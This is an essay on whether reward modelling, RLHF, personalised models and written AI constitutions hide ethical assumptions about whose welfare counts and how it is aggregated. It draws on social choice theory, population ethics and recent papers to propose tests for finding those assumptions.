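
### Is reward modelling neutral?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people can supply enough feedback. This is partly right. They point out that if any acceptable behaviour exists, there is a reward function whose best policies behave acceptably. A reward model can therefore represent very different ethical views. In the 70/30 case, where a new answer makes 70% of people better off by 1 and 30% worse off by 10, one reward model could score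 the new answer above the old one and another could score it below.

But training has to pick one of them, so the procedure that fills in the scores isn't neutral, even though the format is. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons scores the new answer higher because 51.2% of comparisons favour it.

Leike and colleagues also limited their claim to one agent and one user, so there were no other people's preferences to combine. They explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences to use and how to trade them off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that researchers originally designed RLHF for a single person, but that developers almost always apply it to judgments from many people.

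To tell which rule produced a finished model, one has to look at the training procedure or at many cases. In the earlier example of three types of user, the medium-length summary ranked first under both the Borda rule and the prioritarian rule of maximizing the sum of square roots, so either rule would have produced the same chatbot.

### What annotators are there to do

The first premise also assumes that annotators are expressing their own preferences. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that they can play three different roles, which are to extend the designers' judgment, to supply evidence, or to exercise authority. Evidence can concern either facts or a community's views, and this makes a difference to what pooling does:

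| Role | What disagreement means | Does pooling decide whose interests count? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Somebody has misjudged what the designers want | No, the designers' judgment decides |
| Evidence about facts | Somebody is mistaken | No |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Partly, because the sample determines whose views appear |
| Authority | People with a say in the decision disagree | Yes |

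InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022, is an example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly by whether the annotators agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. If annotators are trying to reproduce the researchers' judgments, averaging their labels removes errors without overriding anyone's interests.

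Pooling evidence about facts is similar. If 101 annotators each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a medicine, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Giving them equal votes is then a statistical choice, and a developer could reasonably give pharmacists more weight without thinking that their interests matter more.

Pooling annotators' preferences is fully a choice about whose interests count only if the annotators have authority. Coyne thinks they can have it if they are a random or representative group and the designers have agreed to let them decide. An example is jury learning, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups will determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. Most paid annotators don't have this authority.

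This only partly answers the charge. When annotators extend the designers' judgment, the designers are still weighing people against each other. For example, if they tell annotators to prefer cautious answers about overdoses, they protect users at risk but make the chatbot less useful to nurses. That ethical assumption is in the instructions, so studying the Borda rule won't uncover it.

Developers also often leave the annotators' role unclear. The InstructGPT annotators had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator reading this can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Some annotators may guess at the company's wishes while others vote for what they themselves want, and the logistic loss treats both kinds of label alike.

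### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the more basic objection that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. An annotator who marks an answer as harmful is applying a standard, even if they personally enjoy the answer. On this view, such judgments are data about the standards a system should meet, and an aggregation rule is only a way of processing that data.

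A training rule can differ from its maker's ethical view. A prioritarian might choose a simple majority vote because they distrust anyone's estimates of who is worse off. It would be a mistake to infer from that choice that they reject priority for the worse-off.

That defeats a careless version of the charge, but the developer still has to say what the standard is and why the procedure serves it. *Beyond Preferences* gives the example of asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most say yes. Counting everybody equally makes sense for measuring enjoyment, but copyright holders might deserve a veto if the aim is to decide whether the chatbot should write the stories.

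For judgments about harm, the same paper suggests giving more weight to the people most directly affected. Their views may deserve more weight because they have more at stake, which is a moral reason, or because they know more about the harm, which is a reason about evidence. Both reasons could lead to the same weights, so a developer who publishes only the weights leaves out an important part of their justification.

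The proposed alternative is to align each kind of AI system with standards that the people affected have negotiated, or would agree to. But negotiation also distributes benefits. A well-known solution in bargaining theory maximises the product of people's gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose two people can share 10 units if they make a deal, but otherwise the first gets 6 and the second gets nothing. The solution gives the first person 8 and the second 2, so each gains 2. If both would get nothing without a deal, they receive 5 each.

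*Beyond Preferences* asks for a fair starting position and for terms that nobody can reasonably reject, so it wouldn't have to endorse the 8–2 split. But somebody has to decide which starting positions are fair, and total utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians may give different answers. I think the proposal improves on treating every click as a wish to satisfy, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about how to weigh people.

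### Do the makers state the rule?

After surveying well-known papers on RLHF and related methods, Coyne concludes that their justifications for design choices are often "partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". There are exceptions. The InstructGPT researchers said whose preferences they were following, and Hitzig and colleagues published the formula that gave extra weight to criteria with more raters. Leike and colleagues didn't propose an aggregation rule, but they said they were leaving the question out.

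An aggregation rule can be a hidden assumption even if nobody concealed it, because publishing the loss function isn't enough to state the rule. *Beyond Preferences* credits a 2024 paper with showing that pooled RLHF is equivalent to the Borda rule, and developers had been pooling comparisons for years by then. They could have released all their code and data without knowing which voting rule they were using.

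Developers can also hide a trade-off between people in how they weight different qualities of a chatbot's responses. If a reward model combines helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the weights determine how much help to most users would justify a risk to a few. Coyne notes that any single reward signal involves such a weighting, and recommends separate annotation procedures for different qualities. The company might set the tone, while representatives of the public decide how the chatbot handles political controversies. That makes it clearer who has authority over each quality, but somebody still has to decide what happens when the resulting scores conflict.

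### Do small stakes make the rule unimportant?

The choice of aggregation rule doesn't always change behaviour. Bakker and colleagues found almost no difference between consensus statements chosen using three welfare functions. Someone could also argue that the stakes of most chatbot answers are too low for the choice to matter.

Eckersley replies to this objection that the same conflicts already arise in bureaucracies and in the software that helps them make decisions. Small decisions can also violate principles we care about, and a long chain of them can have large effects. Human feedback helps, but people miss ethical considerations too, and some decision tools discourage them from asking questions.

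Suppose a new style makes each answer 0.001 better for 70% of users and 0.01 worse for the other 30%. Nobody would care about a difference that small in a single answer. But the same people lose every time, so after 1,000 answers, each of the 70% has gained 1 and each of the 30% has lost 10, as in the 70/30 case. If the losses fell on different people each time, everyone would end up about 2.3 worse off.

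The arithmetic also offers the objector some support. For small differences in utility, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line:

$$\sigma(t)\approx\frac12+\frac{t}{4}.$$

The pooled preference rate then follows average utility. In this example, annotators who compare single answers prefer the new style 49.94% of the time, so pooled training with unlimited data would reject it, as average aggregation does. When differences are this small, the Borda rule barely differs from average utility.

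But reliably distinguishing 49.94% from a tie would take about three million comparisons. With fewer, the style that repeatedly harms the same 30% of users could easily win by chance. The approximation also requires people to choose almost at random, and they don't always do so on minor matters. Someone who hates emojis, for example, may reject them every time.

### Is the hidden rule about population ethics?

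Annotators' comparisons involve a fixed population, so pooled RLHF can't favour total over average aggregation or the reverse. It therefore doesn't contain a hidden assumption of total or average utilitarianism, but it can still contain hidden assumptions about how to distribute benefits and whose preferences count.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes moral from social aggregation, which narrows the charge further. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as the benefits to one group and the losses to another, while social aggregation combines different people's judgments. Their example is a system that decides whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Even a single judge has to weigh the child's dignity against the photograph's historical importance, which is moral aggregation.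 If several judges disagree, combining their verdicts is social aggregation.

A system can combine people's votes by one rule and distribute benefits by another. Suppose 100 people vote on who should get a scarce treatment. Sixty want to give it to the sickest patient, and forty to the patient who would benefit most. A system that follows the majority will give priority to the sickest. If 20 of the 60 change their minds, it will maximise the benefit instead. The voting rule is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it whether the system will act like a prioritarian or a utilitarian.

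This separation depends on people voting on moral principles. If patients vote only for the option that is best for them, the voting rule itself determines who benefits. Most chatbot comparisons record an unknown mixture of what annotators enjoy and what they think is right.

Baum and Slavkovik conclude that a vote can't replace moral judgment, because designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Holding a vote moves the moral choice into these earlier decisions, where it is harder to see. For example, a hospital that polls doctors may get a different allocation from one that polls patients.

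#### Systems that affect who exists

Population ethics matters more directly when a system's decisions affect who lives, or for how long. Eckersley mentions tools that allocate medical resources, autonomous weapons, and AI systems that take important actions without their designers' input. Governments already use numerical measures for related decisions. Britain's National Health Service, for example, uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply length of life by a score for its quality.

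Suppose a system compares fertility treatment with hip operations that each add two QALYs. A successful birth outweighs 34 operations if the system counts the child's 70 QALYs, but a few operations may outweigh it if the system counts only the parents' gain. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide whether a new life counts as a benefit, even if they see this as a technical question about what data to include.

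A natural objection is that the system could learn from people instead of following a formula. Eckersley answers that this doesn't avoid Arrhenius's impossibility theorem if the system still learns a complete ranking, because the conflicting intuitions also appear in the choices that human supervisors make. The earlier route to the Repugnant Conclusion shows how:

| Population | People |
|---|---|
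| Small | 10 at utility 100 |
| Mixed | 10 at utility 100 and 9,990 at utility 1 |
| Large | 10,000 at utility 2 |

Suppose a supervisor chooses Mixed over Small, Large over Mixed, and Small over Large. If each comparison appears equally often in the data, Bradley-Terry training gives all three populations the same score. If the comparison between Small and Large appears twice as often as the others, training ranks Small first, Mixed second and Large last, which contradicts the supervisor's other two choices. Which intuition the system gives up therefore depends on how often the developer happened to ask each question. Eckersley proposes making the objective explicitly uncertain.

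Eckersley adds in a footnote that learning from existing people may also favour person-affecting views. Suppose a policy gives people alive today a total benefit of 6 and causes a loss of 100 for people living a century from now. If those alive today discount future losses by 3% a year, they value this loss at about 5.2, less than their benefit of 6, so they approve the policy. The policy also affects people who weren't in the training population. For a system with long-term effects, using a fixed set of annotators amounts to a position in population ethics.

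### Personalised models

If people want different things, a developer can give each of them a different model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for investing in personalisation. When an answer affects only the person who receives it, giving everyone their favourite answer makes nobody worse off, so total, average and prioritarian aggregation all recommend it, and the hidden-assumptions charge does not apply.

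Baum and Slavkovik also defend such choices on principle, citing Amartya Sen's liberalism condition, which leaves some matters to the individual whatever the group prefers. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want their phone to block it, but a filter based on everyone's average opinion would override that wish.

Sen showed in 1970 that this condition can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Suppose a chatbot can send a violent story to Ann, to Ben or to nobody. Ann's first choice is that nobody reads it, but she would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben's first choice is that Ann reads it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person decides about their own reading, Ben reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Ann reading it. Yet both would rather that Ann read it than Ben. A developer can avoid this conflict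 by ignoring preferences about other people's reading, but that means deciding which preferences count.

Like the self-driving car that learns only from its occupants, a personal assistant can harm people who don't use it, for example by persuading a clinic to see its user before other patients. *Beyond Preferences* would let an assistant promote its user's interests only within limits that protect others. Whoever sets those limits needs some view of how much the other patients' losses matter.

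OpenAI likewise describes limiting personalisation, and says that a model's defaults are powerful. People who never change the settings get whatever the company chose for everyone. Personalisation therefore reduces the number of shared decisions, but developers still need a rule for setting the shared defaults and limits.

### Written principles

Developers can also avoid pooling people's comparisons by writing down how a model should behave. In constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a language model judges answers according to written principles. Coyne observes that people's views still enter through the choice of principles and through the judging model, which applies them using what it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. If a representative group chooses the principles, the model extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. Neither version counts votes on each answer,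 but both give some people more influence than others.

#### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which explains the values the company wants them to have. The document is much more explicit about whose interests count than a standard loss function is. It distinguishes Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products, and generally gives them decreasing levels of trust in that order. Claude should also consider the interests of third parties, though it doesn't have to follow their instructions. The document's list of values to weigh includes the welfare of animals and "all sentient beings".

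The constitution is less specific about how to weigh them. A harm matters more if it affects more people, and Claude should take more care when vulnerable people may be involved. The second instruction could be prioritarian, but a utilitarian would also take more care with vulnerable people if the same answer could harm them more. The constitution's example, that vulnerable people are more likely to use consumer products than the version for developers, fits either reading.

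Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response for all of them. They say it should refuse some dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Suppose the answer would give everyone else 0.1 units of benefit. Refusing a million people would lose about 100,000 units, so adding up the effects supports refusal only if the one misuse would do more than 100,000 units of harm. The exercise resembles a sum over a fixed group of people, so it doesn't favor either the total or the average.

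Other parts of the document don't resemble a sum. Claude must not clearly and substantially undermine Anthropic's oversight of AI, even to stop someone else's much more dangerous bioweapons attack. If the attack would do more harm than undermining oversight, total and average aggregation would both favour stopping it, and prioritarian aggregation might too. Askell and colleagues accept this unattractive result because they want Claude to be predictable. The constitution therefore doesn't secretly maximise anyone's welfare function.

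Anthropic says openly that it doesn't want Claude to adopt a fixed ethical framework, and that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions. This partly answers the charge of hidden assumptions, because readers can see which considerations matter. But Claude has to decide case by case how much a harm to one vulnerable person counts against a benefit to many others, so readers can't see that weighting.

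#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a changing document that contains both background values and explicit rules. The survey of about 1,000 people described earlier was one attempt to bring public input into it. OpenAI had an AI model use the Spec to rank the same answers that the participants ranked, and on average the participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

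The researchers then looked for changes that participants widely supported. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It left disagreements among participants for future research.

This is cautious, but leaving a disputed rule alone also favours the people who want to keep it. If 60% of people want a change, 40% oppose it and the company considers the matter too divisive to act on, the 40% get their way. OpenAI gives no figure in its account for how much agreement is enough. It also acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation, so a different AI model might have ranked the answers differently and found other disagreements.

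In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority, because the company could reject what they wanted. Coyne warns that developers can appear to hand responsibility to annotators while keeping control. OpenAI might invite that criticism by naming legitimacy as a goal, but it also describes its internal review and admits that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. Outsiders can see that the company did the final weighing of people internally, but they can't see how it did so.

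### Where the charge holds

Engagement targets differ from the other designs because the set of people they count can change from day to day. A company that maximises total hours of use values ten extra hours from one person the same as one extra hour from each of ten people. Recruiting new users raises the total even if they gain nothing. Mean use per person can rise when light users leave, just as mean satisfaction rose when dissatisfied users left. Askell and colleagues object that products built to maximise engagement can harm their users in the long run. That objection is to what the company measures, so it would still apply if the company combined the hours more fairly.

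An AI system pursuing a long-run objective autonomously could affect how many people are ever born, so its objective raises the full question of how to weigh population size. Growiec and Prettner make this choice visible by giving population size its own parameter. A developer who asked an AI system to "maximise human welfare" without saying more would leave the choice hidden.

In this table, "holds" means that the design depends on a contestable assumption which its makers usually leave unstated:

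| Design | Number of people | Distribution | Standing and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled RLHF | Fails for comparisons between answers, because the same people count under each | Holds when annotators express their own interests; the size of a loss may barely affect the result | Holds unless developers say whose judgment annotators represent and how much each label counts |
| Maximin training | Fails while the groups are fixed | Mostly fails, because the rule is explicit; holds for the assumption that reward levels are comparable | Holds if developers don't justify the choice of groups |
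| Personalised models | Fails for ordinary answers | Fails for private answers; holds for shared defaults and limits | Holds when the model affects people other than its user |
| Written principles | Depends on whether the principles cover decisions about who will exist | Partly holds, because authors may list considerations without saying how to weigh them | Partly fails if the text says whose interests count; holds for the influence of its authors and interpreters |
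| Engagement targets | Holds for who is counted as a user, though not for births | Holds, because an hour counts the same whoever spends it and whatever it does for them | Holds, because heavy users count for more and non-users for nothing |
| Long-run autonomous objectives | Holds unless the objective says how to value additional lives | Holds unless it says how to weigh gains to the worse-off | Holds unless it says how future people and animals count |

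## How to find and state the assumptions

A developer may document who a system's annotators were and how it weighted them. Other assumptions, like the Borda rule in pooled RLHF, can be found only by checking how the system's scores respond to changes in people's utilities. The checks below start with the training procedure and the data, then cover the finished system and what people think the rule should be. Each check can miss assumptions that another would find.

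### Test the rule on an artificial population

Nobody can observe real annotators' utilities directly, but a developer can invent a population with known utilities, simulate its choices and run the usual training on them. The developer can then change one thing at a time to see what affects the aggregation rule's results.

Suppose ten people use a chatbot and the developer is comparing a new version with the old one. Eight of them have a utility of 1 with the old version and 2 with the new one. The other two have 16 with the old version and 15 with the new one. The neutral level is 0. The developer tries four changes:

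- **Stronger objection:** the two people who lose now lose 8 instead of 1.
- **Transfer:** under the new version, each of the two best-off people loses one more unit, and two of the other eight gain one more unit each.
- **Higher baseline:** one of the eight is better off by 20 under both versions.
- **Newcomers:** the new version brings in ten extra people, each at 1.

The table gives the new version's lead over the old one on four measures. The last column gives the share of comparisons that favour the new version if the original ten people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

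| Population | Total | Average | Sum of square roots | Average square root | Pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +6 | +0.6 | +3.06 | +0.31 | 63.9% |
| Stronger objection | −8 | −0.8 | +0.97 | +0.10 | 58.5% |
| Transfer | +6 | +0.6 | +3.43 | +0.34 | 63.9% |
| Higher baseline | +6 | +0.6 | +2.75 | +0.28 | 63.9% |
| Newcomers | +16 | −1.2 | +13.06 | −0.15 | 63.9% |

Here is the stronger objection worked through. Total utility under the old version is $8\times1+2\times16=40$. Under the new version it drops from $8\times2+2\times15=46$ to $8\times2+2\times8=32$, so total and average aggregation switch to the old version. The sum of square roots drops from 19.06 to 16.97, which still beats the old version's 16, because the two people who lose are much better off than the rest. Pooled training also stays with the new version, since

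$$0.8\,\sigma(1)+0.2\,\sigma(-8)\approx0.585.$$

A developer who ran only this test could mistake pooled training for a prioritarian rule. Raising the eight people's baselines by 15 distinguishes the two. The sum of square roots is then 1.36 higher for the old version, because the people who gain are no longer badly off, while the share of comparisons stays at 58.5%.

The transfer doesn't change total or average utility, and it raises both prioritarian scores. The pooled share stays the same only because the extra votes from two people happen to cancel the lost votes from two others. In another population the share could rise or fall, depending on whose choices were closest to an even split and not on who was worse off.

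Adding newcomers distinguishes total from average aggregation and can also measure the neutral level. To find it, the developer varies the newcomers' utility until adding them doesn't change the new version's score. The neutral level is 0 for the total, while for the average it is the mean utility of the existing users, here 4.6, and changes whenever that mean does. Under a critical-level rule, it would stay the same however well off the existing users were. The result of pooled comparisons can't change while the same ten people do the annotating. If the newcomers annotate too, someone has to decide how they would rate a version under which they aren't users. If they rate it at 0, the new version's share rises to 68.5%.

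The results of these tests depend on the invented conditions chosen for them. Armstrong and Mattei simulated 100 voters choosing among 20 options and scored voting rules on a scale from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always choosing the option with the highest welfare. No standard scoring rule came close to the best possible score vector in every setting. When utilities depended on how near voters were to the options in a shared space, the best score vectors differed considerably from those that theory gives for independent voters. A developer should therefore simulate several kinds of population and train the type of reward model that will actually be used on data from each, since shared parameters can change the result. Even then, the tests can't show how actual annotators choose.

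### Collect data that can distinguish the rules

Many datasets contain one comparison per person, or don't record which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues use a small example to show why such data isn't enough for an egalitarian rule. One answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, maximin and any prioritarian sum rank the first answer higher.

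If each person makes one comparison, half the votes go to each answer. The votes would also split evenly if both answers gave everybody 2, and an egalitarian would then have no reason to choose between them. Adding more people would not help, because their votes would split evenly too.

A second comparison from each person helps distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose people make the same comparison twice, without remembering their first choice. If everyone is indifferent, 50% give the same answer both times. In the divided population, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 61% do, because each person leans one way. A few hundred people would usually be enough to detect the difference. In practice, developers would ask each person about two related pairs, so they need to know who made each choice.

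Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, and that developers could then optimise any social welfare function. The last step depends on a model in which a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with no separate term for how well off the person already is.

Developers can also ask people to pick the best of three answers. In the election with 23 voters, 13 people prefer B to C, and nine put B first. The other four must therefore rank A first, B second and C third, which the pairwise totals alone don't reveal. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a model where utilities follow a joint normal distribution, the averages and correlations of people's utilities can be recovered from best-of-three choices but not from pairwise ones. The correlations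 show, for instance, whether people who like a blunt answer also tend to like a short one. But the model makes each person's utilities add up to zero, so it can't be used to identify who is badly off either.

Response times contain information about strength of preference. In the 70/30 case, where 70% of people gain 1 and 30% lose 10, votes could hardly distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 100. A standard model in psychology treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better option, at a speed set by the difference in utility, until it reaches a threshold. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, a utility gap of $d$ gives a mean decision time of

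$$\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}.$$

That is 0.05 units of time for a gap of 10 and 0.005 for a gap of 100. If we record each choice as $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, the mean choice divided by the mean time is exactly $d$.

The division has to be done separately for each person, or for each group with the same preferences. Pooling everyone's choices and times in the 70/30 case gives an apparent average gain of 0.07, although the true average is a loss of 2.3. People with strong preferences decide quickly, so their times add little to the pooled figures and they again lose influence.

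*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that response times can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed, and proposes a method that tolerates small errors in the model of timing. Response times are harder to interpret when people compare chatbot answers, because they spend most of the time reading, and a fast click may come from someone who is sure or someone who isn't paying attention. Comparing two people's times also assumes that they decide at the same speed when they care equally, which is another interpersonal comparison.

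Forcing people to choose between two answers can give a misleading picture of their preferences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether an even split reflects lasting differences between people or views that such a choice can't express. Some annotators might have answered "no difference" or "I'm torn" if the form had included those options.

Other views can't be expressed by comparing single cases. Suppose someone thinks that two neighbourhoods should each get half of a food bank's deliveries. Where they think one delivery should go depends on where all the others went. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show that common views about equality and proportionality have this form, and that case-by-case comparisons can remove all trace of the strongest of them. They recommend asking people directly about their priorities and letting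 them report indecision. In their simulations, reports of indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what people wanted.

None of these choice data measure how well people's lives are going. A developer who wants to give priority to the worse-off has to ask about income, health or whatever else they think welfare consists of, and then defend that measure.

### Re-score the same results under several rules

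If a developer has a utility score for each person or task, changing the aggregation rule takes a few lines of code. Diaz (2024) did this for search engines and recommender systems in *Pessimistic Evaluation*. Researchers usually compare such systems by their mean score over a set of queries or users. Diaz calls average utilitarianism "an implicit value present in almost every information access experiment".

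Much of the data came from TREC, a series of evaluations in which research groups submit results, called runs, for shared search tasks. Diaz re-ranked the runs by leximin, which compares them on their worst queries first. Some runs fell from 6th place to 36th, 12th to 32nd and 16th to 44th. Others rose from 25th to 11th and from 31st to 9th.

Agreement between the mean and leximin rankings varied by task. Diaz measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree on every pair. In a 2021 document-search task, tau was 0.21, so the rankings agreed on only about 60% of pairs. The choice of rule made little difference for one set of book recommenders, where tau was 0.91 and the rankings agreed on about 96% of pairs.

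Plain maximin was nearly useless for this purpose. In a 2021 passage-search task, 83% of runs tied, mostly because a system usually scores zero on at least one query. Leximin removes most of these ties, but its ranking can depend on a few odd queries. Diaz proposes smoothing it by comparing averages of $k$ neighbouring scores. This is leximin when $k=1$ and the mean when $k$ equals the number of queries, so whoever sets $k$ is again choosing how much priority to give the lowest scores.

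The geometric mean, which corresponds to Nash welfare, also requires deciding how to handle zeros. Diaz follows an earlier TREC evaluation in replacing them with 0.00001. A system that scores 1 on 49 queries and 0 on the fiftieth then gets a geometric mean of 0.79. If zeros were replaced with 0.001 instead, it would get 0.87.

Sometimes re-scoring finds no difference because the scores are too crude. If every score is either 0 or 1, the mean, leximin and every prioritarian sum produce the same ranking, because they all count the successes. A company that records only thumbs up or thumbs down could conclude that its choice of rule doesn't matter, when it has discarded the information that would make the rankings differ. Re-scoring also compares only systems that already exist. If developers built all of them to raise the mean, the best system by leximin may not be among them.

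Diaz's queries are the same for every system, so re-scoring them can't separate the total from the average. Climate economics has a precedent for doing so. Economists use models of the economy and climate to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in today's money from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran a leading model, DICE, with two objectives:

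$$\text{total: }\sum_t \beta^t N_t\,u(c_t),\qquad \text{average: }\sum_t \beta^t\,u(c_t).$$

Here $N_t$ is the population at time $t$, $c_t$ is average consumption, $u$ turns consumption into wellbeing and $\beta^t$ discounts the future. The only difference is the factor $N_t$.

The researchers then replaced the United Nations' low population projection with its high one. This raised the social cost of carbon in 2025 by 85% under the total objective, since climate damage would hurt more people, and by 5% under the average objective. Under the total objective, the effect was about as large as that of changing the annual rate of pure time preference from 0.1% to 1.5%, which covers the range climate economists commonly debate. Yet all the leading models of this kind used the total objective, and the researchers found that how to value population had received little attention.

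A label such as "average" still doesn't fully specify an objective. DICE's average objective adds up the averages of each period, but Scovronick and colleagues mention a version that instead divides total utility over all periods by the total number of people. Suppose there is no discounting, and 100 people with utility 6 are followed by 200 people with utility 4. The averages of the two periods add up to 10, the same as if everyone had 5. But the average over all 300 people is 4.67 in the first case and 5 in the second. A company that reports "average satisfaction" over a year faces the same ambiguity if its number of users changes from month to month.

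### Watch the system allocate something

Outsiders often have no access to a company's training procedure or data, but they can give its model something to distribute and observe how it does so. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models hand out tasks to 12 smaller models of differing ability. The tasks were questions about facts or mathematics, arranged in 63 sequences of 50. After each attempt, the allocating model saw updated figures for efficiency and equality. If a recipient failed, the allocating model could give the task to another one.

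Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depended on their length. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient got. If $k$ of the 12 recipients share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, fairness is $k/12$. The overall score was fairness times efficiency, so doubling one made up for halving the other.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
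|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

The models distributed tasks about as unequally as if five to eight recipients had shared them all. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian, but the simple strategies in the table make this hard to accept. A system that pursued efficiency could reach 122, but no model got above 70, and 15 of the 20 scored lower overall than choosing at random. Many seem to have been poor at the task, and the researchers found that some of the strongest chat models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

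"Utilitarian" also has an unusual meaning here. The benchmark treats receiving a task as a recipient's welfare, but efficiency measures correct answers per unit of cost. The recipients' total welfare would therefore be the number of tasks handed out, however unequally the allocator distributes them. It would rise when recipients fail, because the failed task goes to somebody else. The experiment therefore shows how models trade output against equality, not whether they maximise the sum of utility. It also can't distinguish total from average aggregation, because there are always 12 recipients.

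The results depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Prompts that promised rewards for equality or threatened penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, usually with some loss of efficiency. An allocation test therefore measures a model and its prompt together, and a company that wants to disclose the result should disclose which model and prompt it used.

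### Ask people which rule they endorse

Knowing which rule a system follows doesn't show whether people would accept it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a health department, each affecting three equally large groups. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, one proposal made visits $1 cheaper for one group and $101 cheaper for each of the other two, while another made them $51 cheaper for everybody. The first proposal has the larger sum of savings, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, about 133,000 against 10,000.

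The researchers generated scenarios systematically instead of picking striking ones, and tested 102 people in each of four conditions. Participants saw bar charts whose area matched the sum, boxes whose volume matched the product, both kinds of chart, or only the numbers. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, people who saw the bar charts chose the one with the larger product in 165 of 216 responses and the one with the larger sum in 26. With numbers alone, the figures were 116 and 37. The charts that represented the sum therefore didn't lead people to favour it. Participants also preferred the product's choice to those of maximin and of a sum with a penalty for inequality.

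This is good evidence against assuming that everyone adds up benefits by default. It is weaker evidence about priority for the worse-off, because the numbers were dollars, days, minutes and years, not utilities. Someone who thinks that the first $51 of savings does a patient more good than the next $50 can choose equal savings on utilitarian grounds. If utility is the logarithm of the benefit, the sum of utilities ranks proposals exactly as the product of the benefits does. People may also have leaned towards an even split because of the word "compromise". When both rules favoured the same proposal, people who saw only numbers chose it in 56 of 132 responses, not far above the third expected by chance, so many of them may have struggled with the arithmetic.

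Moore and colleagues also checked how often the sum and the product would disagree in existing datasets about moral choices. The rate was 0.7% in one dataset and 1% in another. They give 15% for a third, but their counts (1,521 out of 98,694) come to 1.5%. Disagreements this rare could still affect many people if a system makes millions of decisions.

GPT-4 favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did, whereas the models in Shi and colleagues' experiment gave most of the work to a few recipients. The tasks and models differ, but a developer shouldn't infer how a model handles fairness in general from one kind of question. The same caution applies to people, who may want a different rule for medical care than for a chatbot's tone. Surveys like these cover choices that affect how many people will exist only if the researchers ask about them.

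### Keep the objective uncertain where rules conflict

After these checks, a developer may know that the candidate rules disagree and still have no convincing reason to choose one. Eckersley proposes that high-stakes systems should then use a partial order instead of a complete ranking. In a partial order, one outcome can be better than another, worse, equally good or incomparable. Incomparable outcomes are not equally good, because a small improvement to one may leave them incomparable, whereas a small improvement to one of two equally good outcomes makes it the better one.

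A system can't escape an impossibility theorem by being unsure about just one judgment. The supervisor judged Mixed (ten people at 100 and 9,990 at 1) better than Small (ten people at 100), Large (10,000 people at 2) better than Mixed, and Small better than Large. If the system accepts the first two judgments and treats only Small and Large as incomparable, it contradicts itself, because the first two judgments imply that Large is better than Small. The same problem arises whichever judgment the system treats as uncertain. Eckersley proves that for any theorem that relies on a cycle like this, the system must leave at least two of the conditions uncertain.

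The other option is to give each judgment a probability. Any consistent ranking of the three populations contradicts at least one of the supervisor's three judgments. The probabilities of contradicting each judgment must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities is a third or more. For a cycle of $n$ judgments, Eckersley's lower bound on the largest probability is $1/n$. A system that reports more than $1 - 1/n$ confidence in every judgment is therefore inconsistent.

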